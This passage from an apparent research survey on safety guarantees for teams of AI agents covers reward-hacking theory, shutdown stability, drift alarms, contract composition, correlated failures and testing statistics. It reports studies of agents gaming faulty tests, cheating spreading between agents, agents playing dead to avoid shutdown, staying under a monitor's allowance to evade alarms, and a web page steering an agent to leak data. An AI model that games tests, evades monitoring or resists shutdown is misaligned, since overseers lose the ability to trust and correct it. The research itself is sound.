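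Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to train against a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what people want. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Write J_true(π) for the average reward that policy π earns by people's real standard, and J_proxy(π) for what it earns by the proxy. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

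J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

An optimiser could then move from π to π′, improving the proxy while making the real result worse. Skalse and colleagues prove that if agents may use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, giving every policy the same score. (The only exception is a true reward that is itself the same for every policy.)

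The argument is simplest if policies can be mixed by tossing a weighted coin at the start to choose which one to follow. Suppose a proxy is unhackable and neither it nor the true reward is trivial. Then one policy is best on both rewards and another is worst on both. Mixing these two with different weights gives every value in between on each reward. Any other policy ties with one mixture on the true reward and with one on the proxy. If these two mixtures were different, a mixture halfway between them would score higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, so the proxy would be hackable. The mixtures must therefore be the same, so both rewards rank all policies identically.

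In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable if the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms, but hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen nine times out of ten, and otherwise nothing, earns 1.8 in true reward and 0.9 from the proxy. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1 in both. Training on the proxy would therefore favour cleaning the attic and lose almost half of the true reward.

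By contrast, a useful unhackable proxy always exists for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means limiting the available policies, controlling the optimisation or avoiding it altogether. A hard limit in the payment tool is a way of limiting the available policies.

Their deliberately strict definition counts any loss, however small, and a proxy can be hackable without actually being hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts hacking only if the optimised policy does worse by the true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for proxies, but it does not predict that a particular drift score will fail.

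### Accurate rewards and small divergences

Developers often train language models against a learned reward, a model that predicts how people would rate an output. To limit the effect of the reward model's errors, they penalise the language model for moving away from the original, as measured by the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that Dongre and colleagues use. They hope that a model that stays close to the original will behave much like it.

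*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors in the reward have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while barely diverging from the original model and being no more useful than it. In such cases, a bound on divergence does not ensure that a policy with higher reward is more useful.

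A limit on divergence does not rule out rare, extreme behaviour. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², so that an error above one million occurs in one output in a trillion. A new policy that produces such an error once in 100,000 outputs, and otherwise acts as before, raises the average reward by at least 10, but its divergence from the original is only about 0.00015. If the chance of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10, and the penalty would discourage it.

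If the errors have a light tail and are independent of true quality, the result reverses, and weakening the penalty lets true quality grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. This is somewhat reassuring for those models, but they think the independence assumption probably fails in practice. They also prove only that bad policies exist, not that training would find them. They note that a bounded reward prevents this particular failure. The drift score is bounded too, but averaging can still hide a breach.

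*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful as the tail of the error becomes heavier relative to the true goal.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model, meaning one that always ranks outputs correctly, can lead to arbitrarily slow improvement, because the differences between its scores may be too small to guide training. A less accurate model with larger differences can produce faster gains. Evidence that a learned reward ranks outputs correctly is therefore not enough to show that training on it will go well.

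*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers much more capable agents. Its theorems concern fixed objectives that score only outcomes, not actions. The paper gives conditions under which an agent that perfectly maximises almost any such objective brings about a catastrophe. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

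Here, "catastrophe" means a result below a threshold between what an agent achieves by acting with no information and what it achieves by skilfully pursuing an unrelated goal. A robot with random controls falls over and does little harm, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal could rearrange the world. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the best possible policy, so it does not describe today's purchasing agents. But it suggests that good results from weaker agents may not carry over to stronger ones trained on the same index.

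### A stability theorem for shutdown

A developer may also want to know whether a safe system stays safe when its setting changes slightly. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, study this for one kind of safety, which is that the agent does not resist shutdown. An agent that seeks power will usually avoid being switched off, because it can do nothing once it is off.

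Gunter and colleagues use a formal model made up of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. Some states count as shutdown, and an agent that enters one cannot leave. The index is the expected number of steps before shutdown. A model is "safe" for a limit N and a tolerance ε if every policy within ε of the best possible reward reaches shutdown within N steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that if a model is safe for N and ε, any sufficiently similar model is safe for N + 1 and ε/2, provided that no other state closely resembles shutdown.

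The proviso is necessary. The paper constructs a state in which the agent "plays dead", earning almost nothing and staying there for a long time before becoming active again. Adding this state changes the model only slightly, but nearly optimal agents then never shut down.

The definition can also make a system look safe when it is not. Gunter and colleagues point out that any model can be made to count as safe by giving every transition a 1-in-N chance of leading to shutdown. If N is large, this is a tiny change, and the expected time to shutdown becomes at most N steps. If N is one million and each step takes a second, an agent that would otherwise run forever now runs for nearly twelve days on average, and the definition does not restrict what it does until then. They acknowledge that people would not generally consider this an adequate solution. In terms of the index condition, inclusion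 fails because an agent with a short expected time to shutdown can still cause serious harm before shutdown or temporarily resist it.

A second theorem covers a fixed policy, such as a language model, and limits how fast the probability of eventual shutdown can fall as the setting changes. The limit can be very loose. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which shutdown is still possible. It is close to 1 when shutdown takes a long time. With a single shutdown state, the probability falls by less than

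(1 + 1/(1 − λ))/(1 − λ)

times the size of the change, for small enough changes. If λ = 0.99, this factor is 10,100. To guarantee a fall of less than one percentage point, the change would have to be smaller than about one part in a million, on a scale that adds up the differences over all states and actions. Gunter and colleagues accept that the permitted changes may be too small to be practical.

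They also expect the problem to grow as models improve. The theorem's measure of change depends partly on how differently the model represents test inputs and deployment inputs. A more capable model is better at telling the two apart, so its representations differ more and the guarantee weakens. Developers can at least measure that difference directly.

### Indices as alarms

An index is easiest to justify as an alarm. It can be useful even if some bad states have low scores, as long as it detects enough problems early enough for someone to act.

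At each step, Alqithami's monitor takes the amount by which a statistic exceeds its usual level, subtracts a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and an allowance of 0.01, a sustained rise of 0.05 adds 0.04 per step and triggers the alarm after 13 steps. A rise of 0.008 is smaller than the allowance, so it may go unnoticed indefinitely. An attacker who knows the settings can exploit this by keeping the rise below the allowance.

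In simulations with hostile agents, the median delay before an alarm was 71 steps, and the middle half of the delays ranged from 39 to 177. (The theoretical part of the paper gives a median of nine, which does not match.) A delay of 71 steps may be acceptable if agents gradually compare fewer prices, because the firm can correct the problem later, but it is far too long to stop an agent from emptying a bank account, which takes one step.

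An alarm must also trigger an effective response. In Alqithami's resource game, detection alone did not change the share of violations, which fell only when the framework also patched the agents' software.

To know whether an alarm still works, the developer needs an independent record of what happened. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies AI models for legal reasoning, tracks the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a recent window. A value near 1 is healthy, while a fall towards zero suggests that the model is exploiting the proxy. The office manager could similarly audit a random sample of orders every week and compare the results with the drift score. A second measure in the paper sets its baseline during the first tenth of training, assuming that the proxy and the true reward move together in that period. If they don't, the baseline is wrong, as it would be after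 a bad reference session.

The comparison also has to match how the firm uses the index. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a proxy needs to be validated under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide, although not every proxy becomes harmful under pressure. If the firm starts to retrain or replace agents with high drift scores, the remaining agents may include some that behave badly in ways the score misses. Audits from before the change would not reveal this, so the firm would need to repeat them or keep the score out of training and selection.

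An alarm can also trigger a limit that developers can prove. Suppose the payment tool blocks every order while the reported drift is above 0.2. The claim that no order goes out above that level is a bound on behaviour, and developers can prove it using only the tool's code and the assumption that every order passes through the tool. The proof does not depend on the drift equation or on the score being a good measure of behaviour. But the bound still allows an agent with a reported drift of 0.19 to order the wrong desks.

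## From guarantees about single agents to guarantees about the group

Correct proofs about each agent in a team do not amount to a proof about the team. Suppose each purchasing agent has a verified check that lets it place an order only if the team's spending for the month, as the agent last read it, plus the new order comes to at most 2,000 euros. Two agents both read 1,500 euros, and each then places an order for 400. Both orders pass, because 1,500 + 400 is 1,900, but the team has now spent 2,300.

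Quotas would solve this problem. If three agents may each spend up to 666 euros a month, together they can't spend more than 1,998, whatever they read and whenever they order. But then no agent could buy a desk for 1,100 euros, even in a month when the others buy nothing. If the agents are to share the money more flexibly, the proof has to cover how they affect one another.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

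Engineers usually use contracts to derive guarantees about a group from guarantees about its members. An assume-guarantee contract states that a component will satisfy some property as long as its surroundings satisfy some assumption. Each purchasing agent's contract guarantees that its order will not take spending above 2,000 euros, assuming that spending does not change between when the agent reads the total and when it places the order. This assumption is true for an agent working alone, but with two agents, either one's order can make the other's assumption false.

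To combine contracts, someone must prove that the components' guarantees together imply what each component assumes about the others. The reservation system for the shared ledger meets this requirement because the ledger guarantees that money it has reserved for an agent stays available, which is all the agent needs to assume when it places an order.

Contracts that rely on each other can be circular. If each of two agents promises to keep to its quota as long as the other does, both can exceed their quotas from the start without breaking either promise. Gopinath warns about mutually dependent contracts that have no established starting conditions. Induction over time avoids this circularity by requiring each guarantee to hold at the start and to rely, at every later step, only on what the other components did earlier. A first breach is then impossible, because every assumption held up to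 that point.

Contracts can also be probabilistic. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes such contracts for a single agent, such as a robot that a caregiver sends to check on people in their rooms. One layer of software checks the robot's plan against instructions and policy, another checks that the robot may operate in its current surroundings, and the last controls its movements. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

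Suppose the first layer works in 99 per cent of cases, the second in 99 per cent of the cases where the first works, and the third in 99 per cent of the cases where both work. The whole system then works in about 97.03 per cent of cases (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99). If developers know only that each layer fails in 1 per cent of all cases, they can still conclude that the system works in at least 97 per cent, because the failures cannot add up to more than 3 per cent. Bensalem and colleagues call the extension to several agents "the most important unfinished business in LLM agent runtime assurance".

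### What Gopinath's composition theorem requires

Gopinath's theorem covers hierarchies in which a component may be an agent, a tool or a whole team. A link connects the components of each group. (Gopinath calls the link a clock, because it counts the steps that the group takes together.) The link has its own condition on the group, such as "total spending is at most 2,000 euros". It commits a joint step only if every component agrees to it and the joint change follows the group's rules, and it may also permit a component to act alone. The theorem requires four things:

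- Each component is *faithful*. It agrees only to changes that follow its own rules and preserve its own invariant, and any change it makes alone also preserves that invariant.
- Each component *refines* its specification, meaning that everything it does corresponds to something the specification allows.
- Each link is *sound*. Its condition on the group survives every joint step and every solo step that can occur under it.
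- The group described by the components' specifications and the link refines the specification for the group as a whole.

If all four hold throughout the hierarchy, the whole system is faithful and refines its top-level specification. The proof works upwards from the smallest components. In a joint step, each component does something its own specification allows, and the link has checked the combination. If a component acts alone, either its specification and the link both allow the change, or the change is too detailed to appear in the specification. In every case the link's condition still holds, because the link is sound. The group can therefore serve as a single component of a larger group, and the same argument applies one level up. The theorem allows any depth of nesting, and Gopinath has checked it in Lean.

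In the example of the two 400-euro orders, both agents may be faithful, but the proof fails at the link. A link that lets an agent order whenever that agent's last reading permits is not sound, because the second order takes spending from 1,900 to 2,300 euros. The link would be sound if it compared each order with the current total.

Gopinath also proves a version for supervised AI teams that does not assume the agents are faithful. They may propose anything, because every committed change has to pass a guard. Such a guard may cover little. In one example, two agents share a budget of 10, and their supervisor signs only totals of up to 5. One agent spends 2, the other receives permission to act alone, and the supervisor signs. The second agent then spends 6. The system accepts the total of 8 because it is within the budget, although the supervisor would not have signed it and the signed record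 still shows 2. The theorem still holds, because the guard does not include the supervisor's limit of 5.

Another theorem covers groups that create new agents while running. A new agent must start in a state that its parent's rules allow and stay compatible with its parent. With a budget of 2,000 euros, for example, the parent could keep a list of allowances that add up to no more than that, and each new agent would have to stay within its own.

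Like the verified agent framework, these results apply to a real team only if the barrier is complete. The developer also has to show that the software commits exactly the change it checked, even when messages arrive late or a server restarts. The theorem does not guarantee progress, because one agent can block every joint step by withholding its agreement.

### Why secrecy may not survive

Refinement preserves rules about single traces. If every trace the specification allows obeys the budget rule, and the system produces only traces the specification allows, then the system obeys the rule. Refinement may not preserve secrecy, because secrecy depends on how traces compare. An outsider learns nothing about a secret if, for every trace and every other value the secret could have had, the system has a trace with that other value that looks the same from outside. Computer scientists call properties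 of sets of traces hyperproperties.

A system can lose secrecy just by doing fewer things. Suppose the specification lets an agent open negotiations by quoting any whole number of euros up to 2,000, whatever the manager's secret limit is. A supplier then can't rule out any limit from the quote. An agent that always quotes the manager's exact limit stays within this specification, and so refines it, but it reveals the limit to every supplier who knows it does this. Gopinath's theorem would carry the budget rule up through the hierarchy, but not this kind of secrecy.

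Adding an agent can also reveal a secret. Suppose the secret is whether the manager would pay more than 1,000 euros for a desk, and two agents know the result of the same fair coin toss. The furniture agent posts the true answer if the coin landed heads and the opposite if it landed tails. The computer agent posts how the coin landed. Each post is equally likely to take either value whatever the secret is, so a test of either agent alone would find no leak, but a supplier who reads both posts can work out the answer.

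Teams of language models can leak in less contrived ways. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, describe a coding assistant whose final answer looks compliant even though one of its agents has already put an access token in an internal message. They use "constraint drift" for the way rules lose their force as agents summarise, delegate and pass on work. (This has nothing to do with drift scores.)

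Their remedy is to label sensitive data and check the labels before any transfer. Under a cautious version of this scheme, the furniture agent's post would carry the secret's label because it was computed from the secret, so the system would block the post even though it reveals nothing by itself. The guarantee requires both a complete barrier and software that can identify each action's effects. Identifying those effects is difficult when a language model has paraphrased the sensitive data, so Li and colleagues recommend that the system repair, isolate or escalate an action whose effects are uncertain.

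### When two agents fail together

Developers often add a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose a writer makes an error on 10 per cent of tasks, and a reviewer would miss an error on 10 per cent of tasks. If these failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of tasks end with an undetected error. However, two copies of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

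Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often this happens in 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as adding up orders, applying refund rules and checking names against a watchlist. One agent did its part and handed the result to another, and ordinary code scored both. The first agent always used mistral-small-24b, while the second used one of three models, each on 6,000 tasks. In the table, the overlap is the number of tasks that both agents failed divided by the number that at least one failed.

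| Second agent | Both failed | Only one failed | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 2,177 | 241 | 90.0% |
| Another model from the same vendor | 2,289 | 823 | 73.6% |
| A model from another vendor | 1,987 | 514 | 79.4% |

The two copies of the same model failed on 39.4 and 37.2 per cent of tasks. If their failures were independent, they would have failed together on 14.6 per cent, but they did so on 36.3 per cent. Bad work passed from the first agent to the second could explain some of this overlap, but not all of it, because the overlap also appeared in arrangements where the agents never saw each other's work.

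Using a different model reduced the overlap, but also switching vendors had no clear further effect. The same-vendor replacement seems to do better in the table mainly because it was a weaker model that failed alone on 757 tasks. An odds ratio, which adjusts for differences in failure rates, showed no significant difference between the two replacements. The study tested only one replacement of each kind, so it can't show whether vendors matter in general. It also can't separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing its capability.

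To apply a 90 per cent overlap to the writer and reviewer, let j be the share of tasks on which both fail. At least one fails on 0.2 − j of tasks, so

j = 0.9 × (0.2 − j), which gives j = 0.18/1.9 ≈ 0.095.

The writer and the reviewer both fail on about 9.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 1 per cent if their failures were independent. The reviewer therefore catches about 5 of every 100 errors by the writer, instead of 90.

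The overlap might differ for agents that fail less often. In a smaller test with a much stronger first agent, grok-4.5, the two agents failed on 1.7 and 5.9 per cent of tasks, and the overlap was 29 per cent. With that overlap, the writer and reviewer would both fail on about 4.5 per cent of tasks, still more than four times the rate predicted if their failures were independent.

When every agent in a chain must succeed, shared failures make the chain more reliable because the failures are concentrated on fewer tasks. Multiplying the success rates of the two identical agents predicts that both will succeed on 38 per cent of tasks, but both succeeded on 60 per cent. A developer who assumes that similar agents fail independently will therefore underestimate the reliability of a chain of them and overestimate the reliability of using one as a backup for another.

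### A floor that does not assume independence

If developers know only each agent's success rate, they have to allow for the worst case, in which failures never coincide. Four agents that each succeed on 75 per cent of tasks could then fail on a different quarter each, leaving no task on which all four succeed. The guaranteed lower bound on their joint success rate is therefore zero, which is vacuous.

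Measuring how often pairs of agents succeed together can raise the minimum success rate guaranteed for the whole group. Suppose three agents each succeed on 60 per cent of tasks, and any two of them both succeed on 46.5 per cent. The first agent then succeeds while the second fails on 13.5 per cent of all tasks, and the same is true of the first and third. Even if those failures never coincide, all three agents succeed on at least 60 − 27, or 33 per cent, of tasks. The individual success rates alone would give a minimum of zero.

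Bhardwaj and colleagues turn this reasoning into a certificate. Four agents have 16 possible patterns of success and failure, and the certificate treats the probability of each pattern as unknown. The measured success rates of single agents, pairs and triples limit what those probabilities can be. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the smallest probability that all four agents succeed, consistent with these limits. To allow for sampling error, the program uses a range for each measured rate.

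For four copies of one model on 717 tasks, the certified floor on how often all four succeed was 24.55 per cent using results from single agents and pairs, and 41.16 per cent after adding triples. All four actually succeeded on 53.3 per cent of the tasks. Because they had all done the same tasks, a developer could also have counted those successes and applied an ordinary confidence bound, which gives a floor of about 50 per cent. The linear program is more useful when developers have tested agents in smaller groups but never the whole team.

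Fitting a statistical model of how failures correlate can go badly wrong, although it looks easier. In a simulation with three agents, a fitted model matched the success rate of every agent and every pair, but it put the rate at which all three succeeded at 39.2 per cent when the true rate was 33.0. With 250 tasks, the resulting floor on that rate was correct, meaning at or below the true rate, in 72 of 200 trials. With 2,000 tasks, it was correct in only 2 of 200, because the extra data made the estimate more precise without moving it closer to the true rate.

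The linear-programming certificate doesn't have this problem, but it still assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the same mix. It applies only to the models, tasks and arrangement that the developer tested, so a model upgrade requires a new certificate. The number of patterns also doubles with every added agent, so the method is impractical for a team of fifty.

### Groups that stay stuck

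Agents can also change one another's behaviour. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied this with nine language models and about 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They formed groups of 50 copies of a model, then repeatedly picked one agent at random, told it which opinion each of the others supported and asked for its own. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

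Let m be the number of agents that support opinion A minus the number that support B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if all support A and −1 if all support B. For almost all models and opinions, the chance that an agent chose A was close to

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own preference, with a positive h favouring A. If A counts as 1 and B as −1, an agent's average choice is 2P(m) − 1. The group settles where this equals the current state of opinion:

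m = tanh[β(m + h)].

With β = 2 and h = 0.1, a mild preference for A, the equation has a stable solution at m = 0.97, where nearly all the agents support A, and another at m = −0.93, where about 48 of the 50 support B. The dividing point is m = −0.20. If more than about 30 agents support B at the start, the group tends to move to B and stay there for a long time, despite the preference for A.

Stronger preferences remove the trap. The stuck state disappears when the curve tanh[β(m + h)] only just touches the line m, which happens where its slope, β(1 − m²), equals 1. Solving for h gives the boundary

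h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Groups can get stuck only if β is above 1 and h is smaller in size than h_c, which is about 0.27 when β = 2. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs were inside this region. When De Marzo and colleagues started groups with nearly everyone on the less favoured side, the boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that returned.

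A temporary intervention can push a group into the trap. A group of Gemma agents normally preferred "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification". Adding 35 agents that always supported the second option made the group switch, and removing them did not make it switch back. In a similar test on energy, adding even 225 such agents did not permanently turn a group against renewables.

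De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it departs from the opinion it would reach from an even split. This definition compares the group with its own preference, not with human values, so a group could become "misaligned" by moving to the view that most people hold. The agents only stated opinions and had no tools or tasks. Still, the results mean that tests of single agents, or of groups that start evenly split, may fail to predict how a group will behave, because identical agents can settle in opposite states depending on where the group started.

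### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents copy bad behaviour when they have work to do. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Vaid counted writing code just to get past the test as cheating, which the instructions forbade. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The table gives results from several of the experiments.

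| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Seeing only teammates' honest work | 4% |
| Seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| Seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on an earlier one | 70% |
| New problem, after starting the earlier one with an empty record | 32% |

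Acceptance alone increased cheating. When agents working alone read one sentence saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. But a rejected cheat still gave agents a working method to copy. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them then cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheating agents rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When planted honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12 per cent. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

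The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, while much of the evidence for spreading comes from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the experiments do not measure how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary work. A similar case from outside the laboratory is anecdotal. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an agent in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue.

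These results matter for any guarantee built from tests of agents in isolation. Suppose a developer finds that an agent working alone cheats on 7 per cent of tasks and uses this figure in a contract for the agent. The contract then depends on an unstated assumption that the agent never sees a cheat being accepted, and another agent can make that assumption false.

### Responsibility for the whole system

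In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that, across 12 tasks, teams behaved less ethically than single agents using the same models. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause.

In one of their tasks, Claude models built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than 1,000 dollars per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to give up, because catching 95 per cent of the cases in the test meant treating at least 27 of 100 patients, which would bring the average cost to about 1,445 dollars.

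With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by a manager and eight coders than for those built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A second task, building a news recommender, involved a trade-off between views and misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from the model's capability or from its gap on another task.

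Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it if they noticed. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap in the sepsis task. In the recommender task, they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. In terms of Gopinath's theorem, each coder could satisfy the specification of its own module while no agent took on the link's obligation to the whole.

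A change to the team supports this explanation. The manager wrote a safety document for everyone and made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent. It also worked in the recommender task, except with Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained. Group chats and mutual review did not help reliably. All the models were Claude models, and the teams were compared with a single agent's choice between the two goals, which is not necessarily the right choice.

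### Agents that share a resource

The agents in the sepsis team all had the same two goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different person, as when several researchers share a computing budget. They compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator agent that serves everyone, in 77 scenarios and four simulated settings.

In the computing setting, the score was the value of the work completed, as a percentage of the best possible result.

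| Model | Coordinator | Team that can exchange messages | Team without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

In larger teams, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of 4 to 10 per cent in teams of 16. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved the Claude teams' scores at every size. A budget limit alone cannot rule out this kind of failure, so a guarantee against it must include a progress property.

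In another setting, personal assistants edited a shared order or booking, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was almost always sent to the agent that completed the transaction, but that agent received it before checking out in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs. This resembles the purchasing agents' use of an out-of-date reading of the ledger, and a similar fix helped. The researchers reran failed cases with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when they tried again without the block. A developer could prove that the software enforces this rule, but not that the agent will act on what it reads.

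Teams sometimes do better than a coordinator. In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 teams raised their success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent when they were told to book urgent patients on the same day and to act on information from relatives. The coordinator's rate was 84.3 per cent. The best remedy differed between settings, so a fix that works in one may not work in another.

### Splitting capabilities among bounded agents

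*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a position paper by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, argues that developers should build systems from many deliberately limited agents instead of one general one. It reports no experiments. It argues that a narrow agent is easier to understand and verify, that people can monitor messages between agents more easily than the inside of a large model, and that a system can keep dangerous combinations of abilities apart. For example, an agent that can read both private data and untrusted web pages should not also be able to send messages outside the firm, because a malicious page could instruct it to send the data away.

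The experiments with groups do not refute this proposal, because their teams consisted of copies of general models rather than agents with deliberately narrow abilities. Hyland and colleagues also do not claim that every team is safer than a single agent, only that verification becomes more tractable because it moves to components, interfaces and protocols. That claim is true of a spending limit if the link between the agents is sound, but not of secrecy in general, as the two posts about the coin toss demonstrate.

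Separating private data from outside communication has the same problem. If one agent reads the data and another sends messages, but the first can write freely to the second, the data can still get out. The split protects the data only if the channel between them is narrow. For example, an agent that reads invoices might be allowed to pass on only an amount and a supplier number from a fixed list, so that an instruction hidden in an invoice cannot reach the agent that sends messages. Some evidence suggests that narrower channels also limit the spread of bad behaviour. In Vaid's study, when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, earlier exposure to an accepted cheat made little difference, with 39 per cent cheating after exposure and 32 per cent without it.

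Hyland and colleagues also expect redundancy to protect a system when one agent fails. Results from Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest this protection is weak if the backup runs on the same model. A system of genuinely different specialists might do better, but its developer would have to measure how often they fail together.

Hyland and colleagues discuss several objections. Groups can behave in ways that are hard to predict from their members, some tasks require broad abilities, and useful skills such as planning and persuasion can also cause harm. They reply that a system can still separate knowledge from authority, planning from execution, and proposals from approval. The payment tool does this for the purchasing team.

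They also warn that if the orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others, can see everything and direct all the other agents, the system again depends on one powerful agent. They suggest using several orchestrators with narrow roles that check one another. But orchestrators that are copies of one model may make the same mistakes, so the developer needs evidence about their joint failures before counting the checks as independent.

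## What testing and statistics can establish

Guarantees about groups of agents depend partly on measured quantities, such as how often two agents fail on the same task. Tests provide these measurements, and they are usually the only evidence about the language models themselves. The strength of this evidence depends on how many trials the testers ran and how they chose them.

### The limit after a clean record

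Suppose the purchasing team breaks the budget rule with a fixed probability p in each simulated month, independently of the other months. The chance that n months in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, testers rule out any p that would make such a record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest p that they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

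The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n this limit is close to 3/n. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) gives the general form, 1 − δ^(1/n), for a confidence level of 1 − δ.

After the office manager's thousand clean months, the limit is about 0.3 per cent a month. (A confidence of 95 per cent means that the method sets the limit too low in at most 5 per cent of cases. It does not mean that this particular team has a 95 per cent chance of being below the limit.)

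Large fleets need much longer test records. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, three million clean tests support a limit of one failure per million tasks, or about one a day. Supporting a limit of one failure a year would take about 1.1 billion clean tests. If the true failure rate equals the limit supported by n clean tests, the next n trials have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one failure.

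### Very low failure rates

Testing would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, about 340,000 years, to establish a limit of one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* makes this kind of argument about software for aircraft, reactors and similar systems. In its example, the probability that a system fails during a ten-hour mission should be one in a billion. Testers running one copy of such a system would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

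Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not avoid the problem. In one example, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its developers had removed one bug, and on 0.08 per cent after they had removed six. A line fitted to those data predicted that the program would reach the required reliability once they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take hundreds of thousands of years. Combining several separately written versions does not avoid the problem either, because no feasible experiment could show that the versions fail independently at such low failure rates.

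Butler and Finelli quote the reliability researcher Littlewood, who wrote that even if a system were this reliable, "we could not assure ourselves of that achievement in an acceptable time". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) on the same difficulty. It adds that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

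Testing is more feasible for systems that run slowly in use but can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A manager who would accept one overspent month in a century needs 3,600 simulated months without overspending. Many copies of the team could run these months in parallel, but making them resemble real months is harder.

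### Records with failures and continuous monitoring

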